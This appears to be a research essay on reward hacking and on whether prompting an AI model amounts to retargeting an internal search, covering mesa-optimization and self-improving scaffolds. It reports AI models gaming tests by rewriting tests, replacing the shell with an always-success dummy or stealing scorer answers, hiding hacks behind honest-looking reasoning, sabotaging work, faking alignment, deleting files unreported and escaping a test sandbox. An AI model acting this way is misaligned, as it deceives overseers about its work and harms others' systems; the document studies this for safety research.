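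Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar rates in cybersecurity tests with explicit rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These are minimum estimates because the automated monitor described in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026) may miss some cases.

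Training can also teach a model to ignore a prohibition on cheating. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Partway through, they added an emphatic prompt against cheating but kept rewarding cheating, so the models were rewarded for disregarding an instruction. The hacking rate dropped for a while and then recovered, and the models' reasoning never mentioned the prompt.

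### What else a model learns from cheating

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that the harm from gaming a test may not be limited to the test. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes their experiment. The Anthropic researchers told a model about possible hacks, either in its prompt or through further training on invented documents, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the hacks worked. The model learned to cheat and then misbehaved in unrelated tests, where it sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to agree with its training.

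Anthropic's model and training tasks aren't public, so Golechha and colleagues at AISI repeated the experiment with open ones. They used four models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families and made three hacks available, such as ending the program before the tests run. When the prompt described the hacks but asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to hack in most versions of the training. When information about the hacks came only from about 70,000 invented documents, both Olmo models learned to hack but neither GPT-OSS model did.

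Misalignment was much less consistent than hacking. The worst model trained on documents alone misbehaved an average of 12.8% of the time across six tests, mostly because it framed a colleague 65% of the time in one of them. In two of the four models, the documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, so some of the effect may come from reading about cheating rather than being rewarded for it.

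Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and let the models discover the hacks themselves, and the models found many. GPT-OSS learned to replace the computer's command-line program with a dummy that always reports success, so every test appeared to pass, and it often wrote "let's cheat" first. GPT-OSS and Kimi also both gamed unfamiliar tests more than they had before training. But both models scored about zero on the tests MacDiarmid and colleagues had used, apart from one fault that Kimi had already shown before training. OpenAI similarly found no villainous persona in its late o3 checkpoint.

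The choice of model can't fully explain the difference, because both Kimi and GPT-OSS become broadly misaligned when researchers fine-tune them on bad examples. The documents may have taught the earlier models to treat reward hacking as a single trait with a bad reputation, so that, on the character account, cheating would be evidence of a bad character. However, Anthropic also saw misalignment when it described the hacks only in the prompt. Yudelson and Ivanov admit that their training may have been too short or too narrow. One commenter added that several private attempts to produce broad misalignment this way had failed and gone unpublished, so the published results may overstate how often it happens.

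If a model cheats only on tests that resemble its training tasks, prompts can still retarget it on other tasks. But if cheating changes the model's character, prompts may also become less reliable at setting its goal on tasks that have nothing to do with scores.

### An aim, a habit or a guess

A model that games a test may have learned to aim for reward, may be repeating tricks from training, or may be guessing that the user cares most about the score. If it is guessing, a clear instruction should correct it. If it is repeating tricks, an instruction might fail on familiar kinds of task but work on others. If it is aiming for reward, an instruction will work only if it changes what the model expects the grader to reward.

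Some of the gaming happens because models guess at what people want. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' data-entry setting, telling models to skip a task they couldn't do brought gaming below 3% for every model except Grok, at 7%. Many had apparently not considered skipping acceptable. The late o3 checkpoint often reasoned that its developers wanted to see whether it was "cunning" enough. But this explanation doesn't fit METR's results well. After o3 had planned to steal the scorer's answer, METR asked whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. (On some other tasks, it reliably answered that it had done what the user wanted.) The "no" answers show that o3 could tell its plan went against the user's intention, though they don't prove that it had considered the question before METR asked.

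There is good evidence that open models can learn cheating as a habit. Khalifa and colleagues turned Countdown, the number puzzle, into a coding task with one file for the puzzle and another for the test. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. One of them, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, retargeted the puzzle by changing the target number to match a sum it could do. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, of which 1.2% happened to cheat. After the same reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model cheated on 96% of puzzles, almost always by rewriting the test to accept anything. Fewer than 200 examples were enough to teach it a method of cheating, which the reward then reinforced. One Llama model hardly cheated even after training on these examples.

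Yudelson and Ivanov also favour this explanation for their models, which they think learned a set of tricks and only a weak drive to use them. On new tasks, the models often tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped. In a maze task, they rarely looked for the file that computed the reward, although they exploited it when they found it. A model with a strong general drive for reward would presumably have looked harder.

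The late o3 checkpoint is the strongest evidence for such an aim. It followed hints in forms it is unlikely to have practised, and OpenAI observed very little successful reward hacking in that part of training, so it had few successful hacks to repeat. Even this evidence doesn't settle what the aim was. One commenter argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal would not reveal itself so easily. Another replied that seeking reward had worked throughout training, so the model might do it by default whatever its other goals were.

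Whoever defines the score can still retarget a model like this, much as someone can redirect AlphaEvolve by swapping the verifier. Renaming the field from "reward" to "cost" changed the model's behaviour when emphatic instructions didn't fully do so. A user who only writes the request has less control.

### Demski's objection to o1

Demski's *o1 is a bad idea* (2024) raised some of this worry before o3, arguing that OpenAI's first reasoning model was a step in the wrong direction. Earlier language models had absorbed human concepts from text, so asking for a plan to eliminate cancer didn't produce a plan to eliminate all life. But these concepts are approximate, and strong optimisation can exploit their errors. The more a model's behaviour comes from maximising a reward, the closer its developers come to having to specify exactly what they want. Demski also objected that o1's training rewards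 any text that leads to better answers, so its written reasoning might stop meaning what it appears to mean.

One commenter replied that models that reason aloud could be safer than the alternatives, as long as the reasoning stays honest. Later results are mixed. GPT-OSS announced its cheating, but Kimi never announced its own. In some of Golechha and colleagues' runs, models hacked the tests while their reasoning described an honest solution. This happened more often with a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, probably because the penalty made honest-sounding reasoning easier to keep than honest behaviour.

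Another commenter doubted that training with rare rewards would ever be efficient enough to dominate, and expected any goals it produced to stay close to the training tasks. Demski replied that o1 was still becoming more like a chess program, which learns only from wins and losses. The Kimi and GPT-OSS results are closer to what the commenter expected, while the o3 checkpoints are closer to what Demski expected, though none of these models learned from rewards alone. A third reply was that o1's backtracking still depends on what it learned from text, so its understanding of language would be hard to remove through training.

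METR's exchange with o3 suggests that this understanding did survive, since the model knew what the user wanted and did something else. Replying to a question about earlier predictions, Demski said that systems like GPT-4 had turned out to care about requests, as well as understand them, more than Demski had expected, but that getting systems to care would become harder as they became more capable. On that view, the danger of training on outcomes is that a model may understand an instruction without acting on it.

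### How much current models differ

The company Gray Swan publishes cheating rates for 20 models. Its test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). The table combines rates from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with others reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

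| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. All these developers use reinforcement learning, so heavy reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably produce a model that cheats on most tasks. What developers reward, how well they close loopholes and what training they add afterwards must make a large difference, though we can't tell from the rates which matters most.

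They also don't measure fixity directly. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report it, which could be carelessness rather than pursuit of a score. A low rate could also mean that a tendency is masked, as may be true of production o3.

Models can also behave differently outside the conditions they were tested in. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and spent several days hacking the AI platform Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the incident, which InternetUA calls a prominent example of reward hacking.

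Those agents had coordinated on a shared message board, and other agents' behavior seems to influence whether an agent cheats. In experiments with six frontier models, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Most also copied cheats labelled as rejected, so they probably weren't only inferring what the user would accept. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. If these agents had a fixed aim of getting reward, one example wouldn't change their behavior so much. Their context seems to set what they pursue, even when that conflicts with the instruction.

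## Is retargeting by prompt the same as an internal retargetable search?

A model that does what its prompt asks may have taken on the goal in the prompt, or it may be using the prompt to work out what will score well. In most ordinary tasks, the two would produce the same behaviour. The difference matters for Wentworth's proposal to align an AI system by finding the search inside it and giving that search a new goal. If prompting a model already did this, people would have had most of the proposal's benefits since the first chatbots.

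### Just Retarget the Search

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes a plan that Wentworth calls "Just Retarget the Search". It rests on two assumptions. The first is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that other learning systems would also arrive at many human concepts. The network would then have its own concept of something worth aiming for, such as human values or what the user intends. The second is that training produces a general-purpose search inside the network. With good enough tools for reading networks, people would find the concept and the search, then connect them. In the map S(u, x) = p, they would write the network's concept of "what the user intends" into u.

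Retargeting an internal search would solve the inner alignment problem, which is getting a trained system to pursue the goal its developers chose, but not outer alignment, which is choosing a good enough goal. Wentworth doesn't consider the plan robust enough for a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. People would probably also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, before a half-formed search could end up with an unintended goal.

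Either assumption could be wrong. A later post, *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, argues that the network may have only a very fuzzy concept of what people care about. For example, a model that learned about kindness by predicting text may never have needed to work out what counts as kind in hard cases.

Wentworth's main argument for the second assumption, in *What’s General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, is that training favours compact solutions. If a solution needs few of the network's parameters, the rest can take many values without spoiling it, so training is more likely to find it. A single search that accepts any goal is more compact than a separate routine for each goal. Ivan Vendrov objected in the comments that this argument implies GPT-3 could be shrunk by a factor of 10 to 100, whereas performance drops sharply after a factor of about two. Vendrov still ended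 up expecting inner search more than before. Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher, gave another reason to expect inner search. Agents in the real world often face situations for which they can't have memorised a response. That is a good reason to expect generalisation, but search may not be the only way to achieve it.

### Shah's objection and the outermost call

In the thread under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted the second assumption because a model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or even a million, but then the result depends mostly on how it came up with those plans. Changing the goal it uses to choose among them wouldn't necessarily help, just as a new evaluator prompt can't get a balanced essay out of a model that proposes only persuasive ones.

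Wentworth replied that this describes brute-force search, and that a better search could generate heuristics for a new goal by relaxing the problem. Shah then described two possible designs. In the first, the whole system is one search with one goal, and training would presumably fill it with shortcuts that serve only that goal. In the second, the search is a subroutine that the rest of the system calls with whatever problem comes up. Wentworth had roughly the second design in mind.

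Shah found this puzzling because some other part of the system must then decide what to search for. The plan seemed to be to remove that part and hard-wire a concept such as human values in its place. Shah asked why, if that didn't cripple the system, training hadn't already done the same with the concept of reward.

Wentworth answered that a search that calls itself on smaller problems has to accept many goals, and that only the outermost call needs retargeting. In the delivery example, the outermost call searches for the cheapest plan, and inner calls search for a ferry or a place to refuel. Shah accepted this as a plausible design but still expected real systems to be tuned to their training tasks, with search playing a minor part. Wentworth's answer explains why the inner calls must be flexible, but not why training would leave the outermost goal as anything other than reward.

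Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about whether someone with full access to an adult's brain could retarget that person's search. Shah expected that they couldn't, while Wentworth thought they could, because people take on all sorts of assignments. For example, one colleague had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas. But an assignment from an employer is more like a prompt than a direct change to the brain. The colleague presumably shipped the books for reasons they already had, such as wanting to do the job well, and the request didn't replace those reasons. Wentworth seems to have partly recognized this, predicting that a person with a hard-wired target would pursue it single-mindedly and be quite unlike a normal human.

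### What the chess engine lacks

The chess program Stockfish uses estimates that help it win but would be useless if its goal were to keep as many pawns as possible. The commenter who raised this case also argued that good heuristics multiply a system's speed. Sorting ten items by shuffling them at random takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, while quicksort, which uses the structure of the problem, needs a few dozen comparisons. A search that loses its specialised heuristics may therefore become hopeless instead of slightly worse. A network could have an excellent concept of human values and still have no quick way to tell which actions serve them in the long run.

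One reply was that a system this specialised wouldn't be generally intelligent, and most of the danger comes from systems that are. The objector answered that general systems also pursue some goals better than others. People can set out to build large cubes of iron, but they are much better at seeking status. A retargeted AI might likewise pursue human values so clumsily that it lost out to unmodified AIs. The other side expected less competition and thought a clumsy effort would be good enough. Another commenter suggested that reading the search's goal would be valuable even if nobody could replace that goal, because developers who saw the wrong one emerging could restart training.

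This objection applies just as much to prompts. If Stockfish could read English, asking it to keep its pawns wouldn't give it the missing estimates. The problem is smaller for language models because they have learned from text about nearly everything people try to do. It should be smallest for common goals and largest for goals that nobody has written about.

### Ruthenis and Shah on reasoning models

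The argument resumed in December 2024, after OpenAI had shown its o-series reasoning models. When someone repeated Shah's point that search is inefficient compared with heuristics, Ruthenis called the point ironic in retrospect. Researchers were now excited about letting models think for longer, at great expense, which looked to Ruthenis like babble and prune, the kind of search everyone had agreed was wasteful.

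Shah stood by the original claim. In Shah's view, getting better answers from longer thinking is very different from having an explicitly represented goal that someone could locate and replace. Shah seriously doubted that the first AI systems to transform the world would have such a goal, but was unsure about later superintelligences.

Ruthenis then argued that the charge of inefficiency applies to brute-force search, not to the constraint-by-constraint search Wentworth had described. Ruthenis agreed that there were better arguments against easy retargeting, and expected many learned algorithms to be messy. But if the o-series developed as its enthusiasts hoped, Ruthenis argued, much of AI capability would depend on a search that people could redirect by changing one compact element, either the prompt or the evaluator.

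In January 2025, Shah agreed that near-future systems would be easy to redirect in this way, but added that this was nothing new, since any chatbot behaves differently when its prompt changes. If that remained true up to superintelligence, Shah would conclude that alignment had turned out not to be a problem, because models had never started to scheme or to exploit mistakes in human supervision. Shah considered this plausible, but a plan such as Wentworth's is meant for the case where something does go wrong, so its prospects have to be judged on that assumption. Ruthenis thought the discussion had drifted from their main disagreements and did not pursue the point.

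By the end, they agreed about how the models behave but still disagreed about what this implies about the inside of the network. Shah has the stronger argument, partly because Ruthenis's compact element fits some systems much better than others. AlphaEvolve has an evaluator that a programmer can replace, but a reasoning model working alone uses the same weights to propose and judge each step, and it no longer has the grader from training. Even a compact prompt may cause changes inside the network that are not compact.

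### Three systems that obey the same instructions

Imagine three delivery planners that give equally good answers to every ordinary request.

System A is a conditional policy. It has learned which plans go with which requests and produces a plan without comparing alternatives. The return-conditioned policies described earlier are a simple example of a conditional policy.

System B searches, and the prompt sets its goal. If m is the message and u_m is the goal that the message states, B returns

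p = argmax_p u_m(p, x)

which means the plan p that scores highest on u_m in situation x.

System C also searches, but always for a high rating, r. It reads the message as evidence about what the raters will reward:

p = argmax_p E[r | p, x, m]

where E[r | …] is the rating it expects. When raters reward plans for doing what the message asked, B and C choose the same plan. C is what Shah's question about reward points to, with a fixed outermost goal and flexible inner ones.

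Suppose the motorway plan costs €420 and takes 9 hours, and the toll-free plan costs €350 and takes 13 hours. The message is a request for the cheapest plan, but according to an attached note, the company's dashboard rates planners only on speed.

| Test | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction favours low cost but the rating favours speed | Depends on its training examples, probably toll-free | Toll-free | Motorway |
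| The request is to cross as many rivers as possible | A familiar kind of route, perhaps a scenic one | Searches for river crossings, with few useful heuristics | Searches for a plan that raters will believe crosses many rivers |
| A researcher overwrites the internal representation of the request | Switches between familiar requests | Pursues the new goal, including unfamiliar ones | Switches until it works out again what raters want |
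| A researcher overwrites the aim of getting a high rating | Has no such aim | Has no such aim | Pursues the new aim and stops caring about the dashboard |

The first test is not decisive. A could also produce the motorway plan if its training had often paired such notes with fast plans, and B could if it mistook the note for an instruction. C could produce the toll-free plan if it didn't notice the note or didn't believe it. Varying the note's form helps, because a habit should fail on forms that training never covered. The late o3 checkpoint that decoded a hint in an obscure programming language is therefore better evidence for something like C than another ordinary case of gaming would be.

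The second test has a similar weakness. A search with poor heuristics can do as badly on an unfamiliar goal as a policy that doesn't search at all. Giving the system more time should help to tell them apart, since even a weak search improves with more attempts, while extra time doesn't help A. In the comments under *What’s General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, Nathan Helm-Burger suggested a sharper test of whether an agent can invent heuristics for a new problem or only reuses a few old ones.

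The new goal should also be hard to check, so that B can be separated from C. C has to find real crossings if raters can count the rivers on a map, but not if they read only a summary and may score a road that runs beside a river as highly as one that crosses it.

The third test is the closest to what researchers have done so far, and all three systems can pass it. The vectors that switched a model from one simple task to another would work in A as long as both tasks were familiar. In C, the same experiment would change the system's belief about what raters want, and therefore its plan. The researcher might then conclude that the search had a new goal, although its outermost goal was still a high rating and later evidence could undo the change. They could check for this by leaving the note about the dashboard in place and seeing whether the plan shifts back towards speed.

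### Which property implies which

A system that can be retargeted by prompt doesn't necessarily contain a search that can be retargeted. System A, for example, follows new instructions but has no search to retarget. Following a wider range of instructions wouldn't establish that a system has one either, because the theorem of Richens and colleagues shows only that broad competence implies a model of the world, and a huge lookup table would satisfy the theorem too.

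A search can also be internally retargetable without being retargetable by prompt. For example, a chess network might search for moves that serve an objective stored in one variable. Overwriting that variable would retarget the search, but no prompt could do so if the network's inputs never affected the variable. C is a partial case, because a prompt can change its current search target but not the underlying objective that target serves.

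If changing the prompt changes the answer, the activations must carry the difference, so overwriting enough of them will also change the answer. This implication is weak because, in the extreme case, it means overwriting everything the network computed from the prompt, which amounts to giving it another prompt. Wentworth's plan needs much more: a compact goal that the search uses and that people can change separately.

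Prompts will retarget a network's internal search if the search is retargetable and training has also taught the network to copy the prompt's goal into the search's outermost call. The first condition alone is not enough. System B meets both. In B, prompting already does most of what Wentworth wanted, although overwriting the goal directly might still protect B from instructions an attacker planted in the text.

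In C, by contrast, the prompt doesn't change the goal that matters, so Wentworth's plan would achieve something no prompt could. Ease of prompting is therefore poor evidence about whether the plan would work where people most need it. It is also poor evidence that they will need the plan, since A and B are just as easy to prompt as C.

### A large table of shallow circuits

One argument from 2026 is that language models are closest to A. By early 2026, models could do long and difficult jobs, yet they weren't the relentless optimisers that many people in AI safety had expected from systems this capable. The proposed explanation is that a model is something like an enormous lookup table whose entries are small computations, or circuits, instead of answers. Each circuit is shallow, meaning it takes few steps in a row, but the network can hold a huge number of them because they share neurons,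 and one circuit can use another's output.

Networks are much wider than they are deep. GPT-3 represents each token with 12,288 numbers, and a circuit needs only about 14 rounds of pairwise addition to sum that many products. On this account, something equally shallow picks which circuits to use. This would explain why models often try one strategy after another without learning much from each failure, and why their cheating tends to look opportunistic, with little effort to hide it afterwards or fit it into a larger plan.

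If this is right, a single pass through the network has no goal slot, so Wentworth's plan has nothing to overwrite. According to the argument, developers could instead align a model by strengthening good circuits and weakening bad ones, since no circuit is complex enough to scheme by itself. One very speculative guess in the argument is that a trillion-parameter model has fewer than a quadrillion circuits, few enough for thorough training to check nearly all of them. One critic replied that alignment built from so many pieces would probably hold only in situations resembling the training data. That seems a serious problem, since the circuits can combine in more ways than anyone could test.

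*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) proposes a cruder theory, that a model can do the tasks that are similar enough to ones it was trained on, and no others. If so, a task's rarity should lower models' performance more than people's. The test case is chmess, a version of chess with slightly different rules but the same goal of winning. It complements the Stockfish example, where asking for pawns changes the goal but not the rules.

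The word "similar" makes the theory hard to test. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly as many planning problems when random strings replaced every meaningful name, and OpenAI's models have solved open problems whose answers can't have been in any training data. A defender could reply that the underlying steps were familiar, but no success can refute the theory unless it defines "similar" in advance.

A literal table is impossible for all but small problems. A table with a row for every 100-bit problem would need about 10³⁰ rows. A circuit that simulates t steps of a computer program needs roughly t² parts, so if a search takes n³ steps on an n-bit problem, the circuit needs about n⁶ parts, or 10¹² when n is 100. The 2026 argument fills its table with circuits because they are so much smaller than a literal table. But a circuit that simulates a long search also has to be deep, and a single pass is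 shallow, so the model has to spread a long search over many tokens.

Several replies to the shallow-circuits argument concern this step from one pass to many. Its author suggested that a token carries only about ten bits, which would make a reasoning model like a line of people who each hear one sentence, add a word and pass it on. Others pointed out that at each new token the model can also read the internal states it computed for earlier tokens, as long as they come from lower layers, and these hold far more than ten bits. Another reply was that human thoughts also come from fairly crude mechanisms and still add up to planning. The author conceded that long chains of thought make the argument less reassuring, but hadn't worked out by how much.

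So the argument may be right about a single pass without settling what the whole process does. A model could work like A at every token and like B over 10,000 tokens, if it keeps restating the prompt's goal in its text and checking its progress against it. Over those tokens it could also work like C, if its text keeps returning to how a grader will score the answer. In either case, part of the goal would be in writing, where people could read and edit it without finding a variable in the network. How much control that gives them depends on whether the text guides the search, which it didn't in the models trained on swapped mazes.

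## Does a scaffold with a written objective count as a mesa-optimizer?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer that another optimizer, called the base optimizer, found while looking for something that does well at a task. In machine learning, the base optimizer is usually gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights. A tree-search wrapper resembles a mesa-optimizer because it searches for high-scoring answers. However, its goal is a sentence that anyone can read, and Hubinger and colleagues were worried about goals that nobody had written down.

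The definition has three conditions.

1. A base optimizer produced the system.
2. The system searches internally.
3. The system explicitly represents the objective that its search uses.

Good results alone don't satisfy any of the definition's conditions. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so, because the person who designed it did the searching. The definition doesn't require a separate agent hidden in the network, because the network itself is the mesa-optimizer if it runs such a search.

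### Models, wrappers and loops

A bare model with a goal in its prompt meets the first condition, because training produced it. The second is uncertain. A single pass probably does little searching, while a long chain-of-thought may do a lot. Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect some search in networks that face varied tasks. Suppose training can apply a total amount of optimization P, and the tasks fall into N kinds that each need a different policy. If a learned search contributes x to every task and costs f(x) to build, each kind of task gets

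(P − f(x)) / N + x

With P = 1,000, a search that contributes 10 and uses up 200 of that does worse than no search for 10 kinds of task (90 against 100) but better for 100 kinds (18 against 10). Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and it ignores whether training can find the search. The third condition is also uncertain for a bare model. The goal is in the prompt and leaves traces in the activations, but the experiments described earlier don't show a search using those traces as its objective.

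The hand-written wrapper searches and has an explicit objective, but it fails the first condition because a programmer wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues similarly treat chess programs with hard-coded tree search as optimizers that people built on purpose. They suggest that hard-coded search might make a network less likely to learn a hidden search of its own, since it would gain less by doing so.

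Excluding scaffolds is not entirely clear-cut, because developers also find them by trial and error. Lin, Sheng and colleagues (2024) describe developers running a scaffold on sample requests, seeing where it fails, and editing the prompt, tools or code. In that sense the developer is a base optimizer, like the designer of the bottle cap. The important difference from mesa-optimization is that the developer chose the scaffold's written objective and knows what it is.

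An agent loop combines a model produced by training with code written by a person. Any search happens in the text the model generates, but the loop can make that search easier. Hubinger and colleagues expected a network that could save and recall information to be more likely to become a mesa-optimizer, because it could build on intermediate results. In 2019, they described a hypothetical network that stores information from one episode to the next. Today's agents do something similar when they load notes from earlier sessions.

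### Scaffolds designed by a program

A scaffold meets the first condition more easily when a program designs it. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had a language model (the "meta agent") write new scaffolds as Python functions.

1. The program starts an archive with known designs, such as chain-of-thought.
2. The meta agent reads the archive, describes a new design and writes the code.
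3. The program tests the design on validation tasks, and the meta agent can repair errors up to five times.
4. The program adds the design and its score to the archive, and the cycle repeats.

One experiment ran for 25 rounds on small visual puzzles. In the third round, the meta agent proposed a design that generates several answers, refines them and combines the best. The best later design also gathered criticism from simulated experts on traits such as efficiency and simplicity. The outer search scored designs on accuracy, so the scaffold it found contained criteria that differed from the search's own.

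In the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), each coding agent rewrites its own code, without a separate meta agent, and a benchmark tests the result. Over 80 rounds, the share of software-repair tasks solved on the SWE-bench benchmark rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, although the language models' weights never changed. One improvement was a workflow that makes several attempts at a task and has another model choose the best.

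A scaffold of that kind can meet all three conditions. Adapting a pair of formulas from Hubinger and colleagues,

c* = argmax_c O(c)

c*(x) = argmax_{y ∈ Y} J(y, x)

The outer search looks for the code c with the highest benchmark score O. That code makes a set of attempts Y at task x and returns the one with the highest grade J from the judging model. The benchmark score doesn't directly depend on what J rewards. Suppose the judge's instructions favour short patches. If short patches usually work on the benchmark, the scaffold will score well. But on a security flaw that requires changes to ten files, it may choose a patch that changes only one.

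Automated design can also produce scaffolds that don't search. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the Darwin Gödel Machine so that it could also rewrite its procedure for improving agents. The evaluation stayed fixed, as did the method of choosing parents in the main experiments. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. The search moved from telling the model to be rigorous to giving it checklists and decision rules, and the median test score rose from 0.0 to 0.710. The first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. A scaffold that only applies a checklist is like the bottle cap, because optimization produced it but it doesn't optimize anything itself.

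The part of a hyperagent that rewrites agents does search, but its assigned task is to improve other programs, which Hubinger and colleagues call meta-optimization. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), which is about evolving optimizers, also describes meta-optimization. In mesa-optimization, by contrast, a search appears because it helps with some other task, such as repairing software.

| System | Did a base optimizer produce it? | Does it search? | Is the objective explicit within it? | Mesa-optimizer? |
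|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model with a prompted goal | Yes, through training | Possibly, mostly over long texts | In the prompt, but perhaps not in a form that a search uses | Unclear |
| Hand-written tree search | No, a programmer wrote it | Yes, in code | Yes, in the evaluator prompt | No, an optimizer by design |
| Agent loop | Only the model | Only if the model does | Yes, in the context | Partly |
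| Scaffold found by automated search | Yes, through the outer search | Yes, if it compares candidates | Yes, if it states the judge's criteria | Yes, if it meets both conditions |

### What counts as the system

These verdicts depend on what counts as the system. If the system is only the weights, the same model gets the same verdict in all four rows. The user's goal isn't in the weights, so they could count as a mesa-optimizer only if they contained some other objective, such as getting a high rating.

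If the system includes the context, it also includes the prompted goal. A model that searches for whatever its prompt requests would then count as a mesa-optimizer, and so might the model in an agent loop. The model in a tree search still wouldn't, because each call only proposes or grades a few steps. Only the whole program contains the full search, and whether the program counts depends partly on who or what wrote its code.

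Researchers set the boundary of the system in different places. Lin and colleagues treat the weights as one part of a larger model whose prompts, tools and code can also be trained, with a language model making the edits. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) puts the Darwin Gödel Machine's code and archive inside the system and treats calls to the language model as an outside resource. On that view, the outer search produced the code but only used the language model.

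Some evidence supports treating the code as a separate product. The Darwin Gödel Machine developed its best SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers ran that agent's code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, it solved 59.5% of 200 tasks, while the original agent solved 19.0% with the same model. With o3-mini, the figures were 33.0% and 23.0%. The improvements carried over to other models, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the model.

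The first condition also assumes that a system is fully produced before it is used. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own scaffold, especially its tools, while it works on a task. Such a system searches for a better scaffold and for a solution in the same run.

### Search, control and prediction

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that whether a network "truly" performs mesa-optimization isn't a meaningful question, since even an attention layer could count as a search under a loose reading. The post focuses on the kinds of mesa-optimization that could plan a catastrophe and places them on a spectrum. A language model that reasons step by step over a long context is at the low end. A model that also plans in a scratchpad or database is in the middle. An AI that simulates much of the world and chooses the plan with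 the best simulated result is at the top.

A scaffold can move a model along this spectrum without changing its weights. Current agents with task lists and stored notes already fit the middle description. The post predicts a messy collection of heuristics inside the network. It compares them to the instincts of a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has little time to search but built those instincts through years of searching.

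One person has made the broader claim that every large language model since GPT-3 is a mesa-optimizer, because these models learn from examples in the prompt, but accepted that this uses the term in a weak sense. A commenter under *Clarifying mesa-optimization* cited an experiment in which a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) given a few examples performed about as well as a small network trained on them for 5,000 steps. This is good evidence that the transformer learns from its prompt but weaker evidence that it runs a search, and it doesn't show that the transformer has a lasting aim.

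In a later exchange, one participant suggested calling this kind of ability "mesa-induction". A network can learn to make good predictions without using them to steer anything, and evidence that it plans ahead may only show that it predicts well. The other participant accepted the term but considered induction a restricted kind of optimization. The distinction fits the rhyming experiments, where preparing for "rabbit" could be part of predicting how a poem continues. It fits less well when a scaffold turns the predicted text into commands, because the predictions then have effects whatever the network does internally.

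Demski's *Selection vs Control* criticises the 2019 definition for covering only one of two kinds of optimization. A selection process tries many options and keeps the best, so its failed attempts do little harm. A control process follows a single path, and each action has real consequences. A heat-seeking missile can hit its target by correcting its course with fixed formulas, without comparing plans. A chess program does both, since it searches through many moves but can play only one. An agent that sends emails is also a control process, and the definition includes it only if it also searches.

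*Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* argues that searchers and controllers are equally concerning if they are equally effective. The usual reason to worry less about controllers is that a network is unlikely to have memorised good strategies for an objective it wasn't trained on. That reason is weaker for agents built on language models, which have learned strategies for many objectives from text.

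### What a readable goal changes

The label matters mainly for the danger it was meant to identify. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and either goal would earn the same training scores. If it searches for red things, it will pursue them just as capably in a building with blue doors. Developers choose the training objective, but they don't directly choose the one the network learns, and they may be unable to read it.

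If an agent's goal is written in a file, people can read it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, argue that this makes agents much easier to align. Their language agents consist of a language model and files that record beliefs, desires and plans in ordinary sentences. The argument doesn't require the agents to have real mental states, only to behave as though they do.

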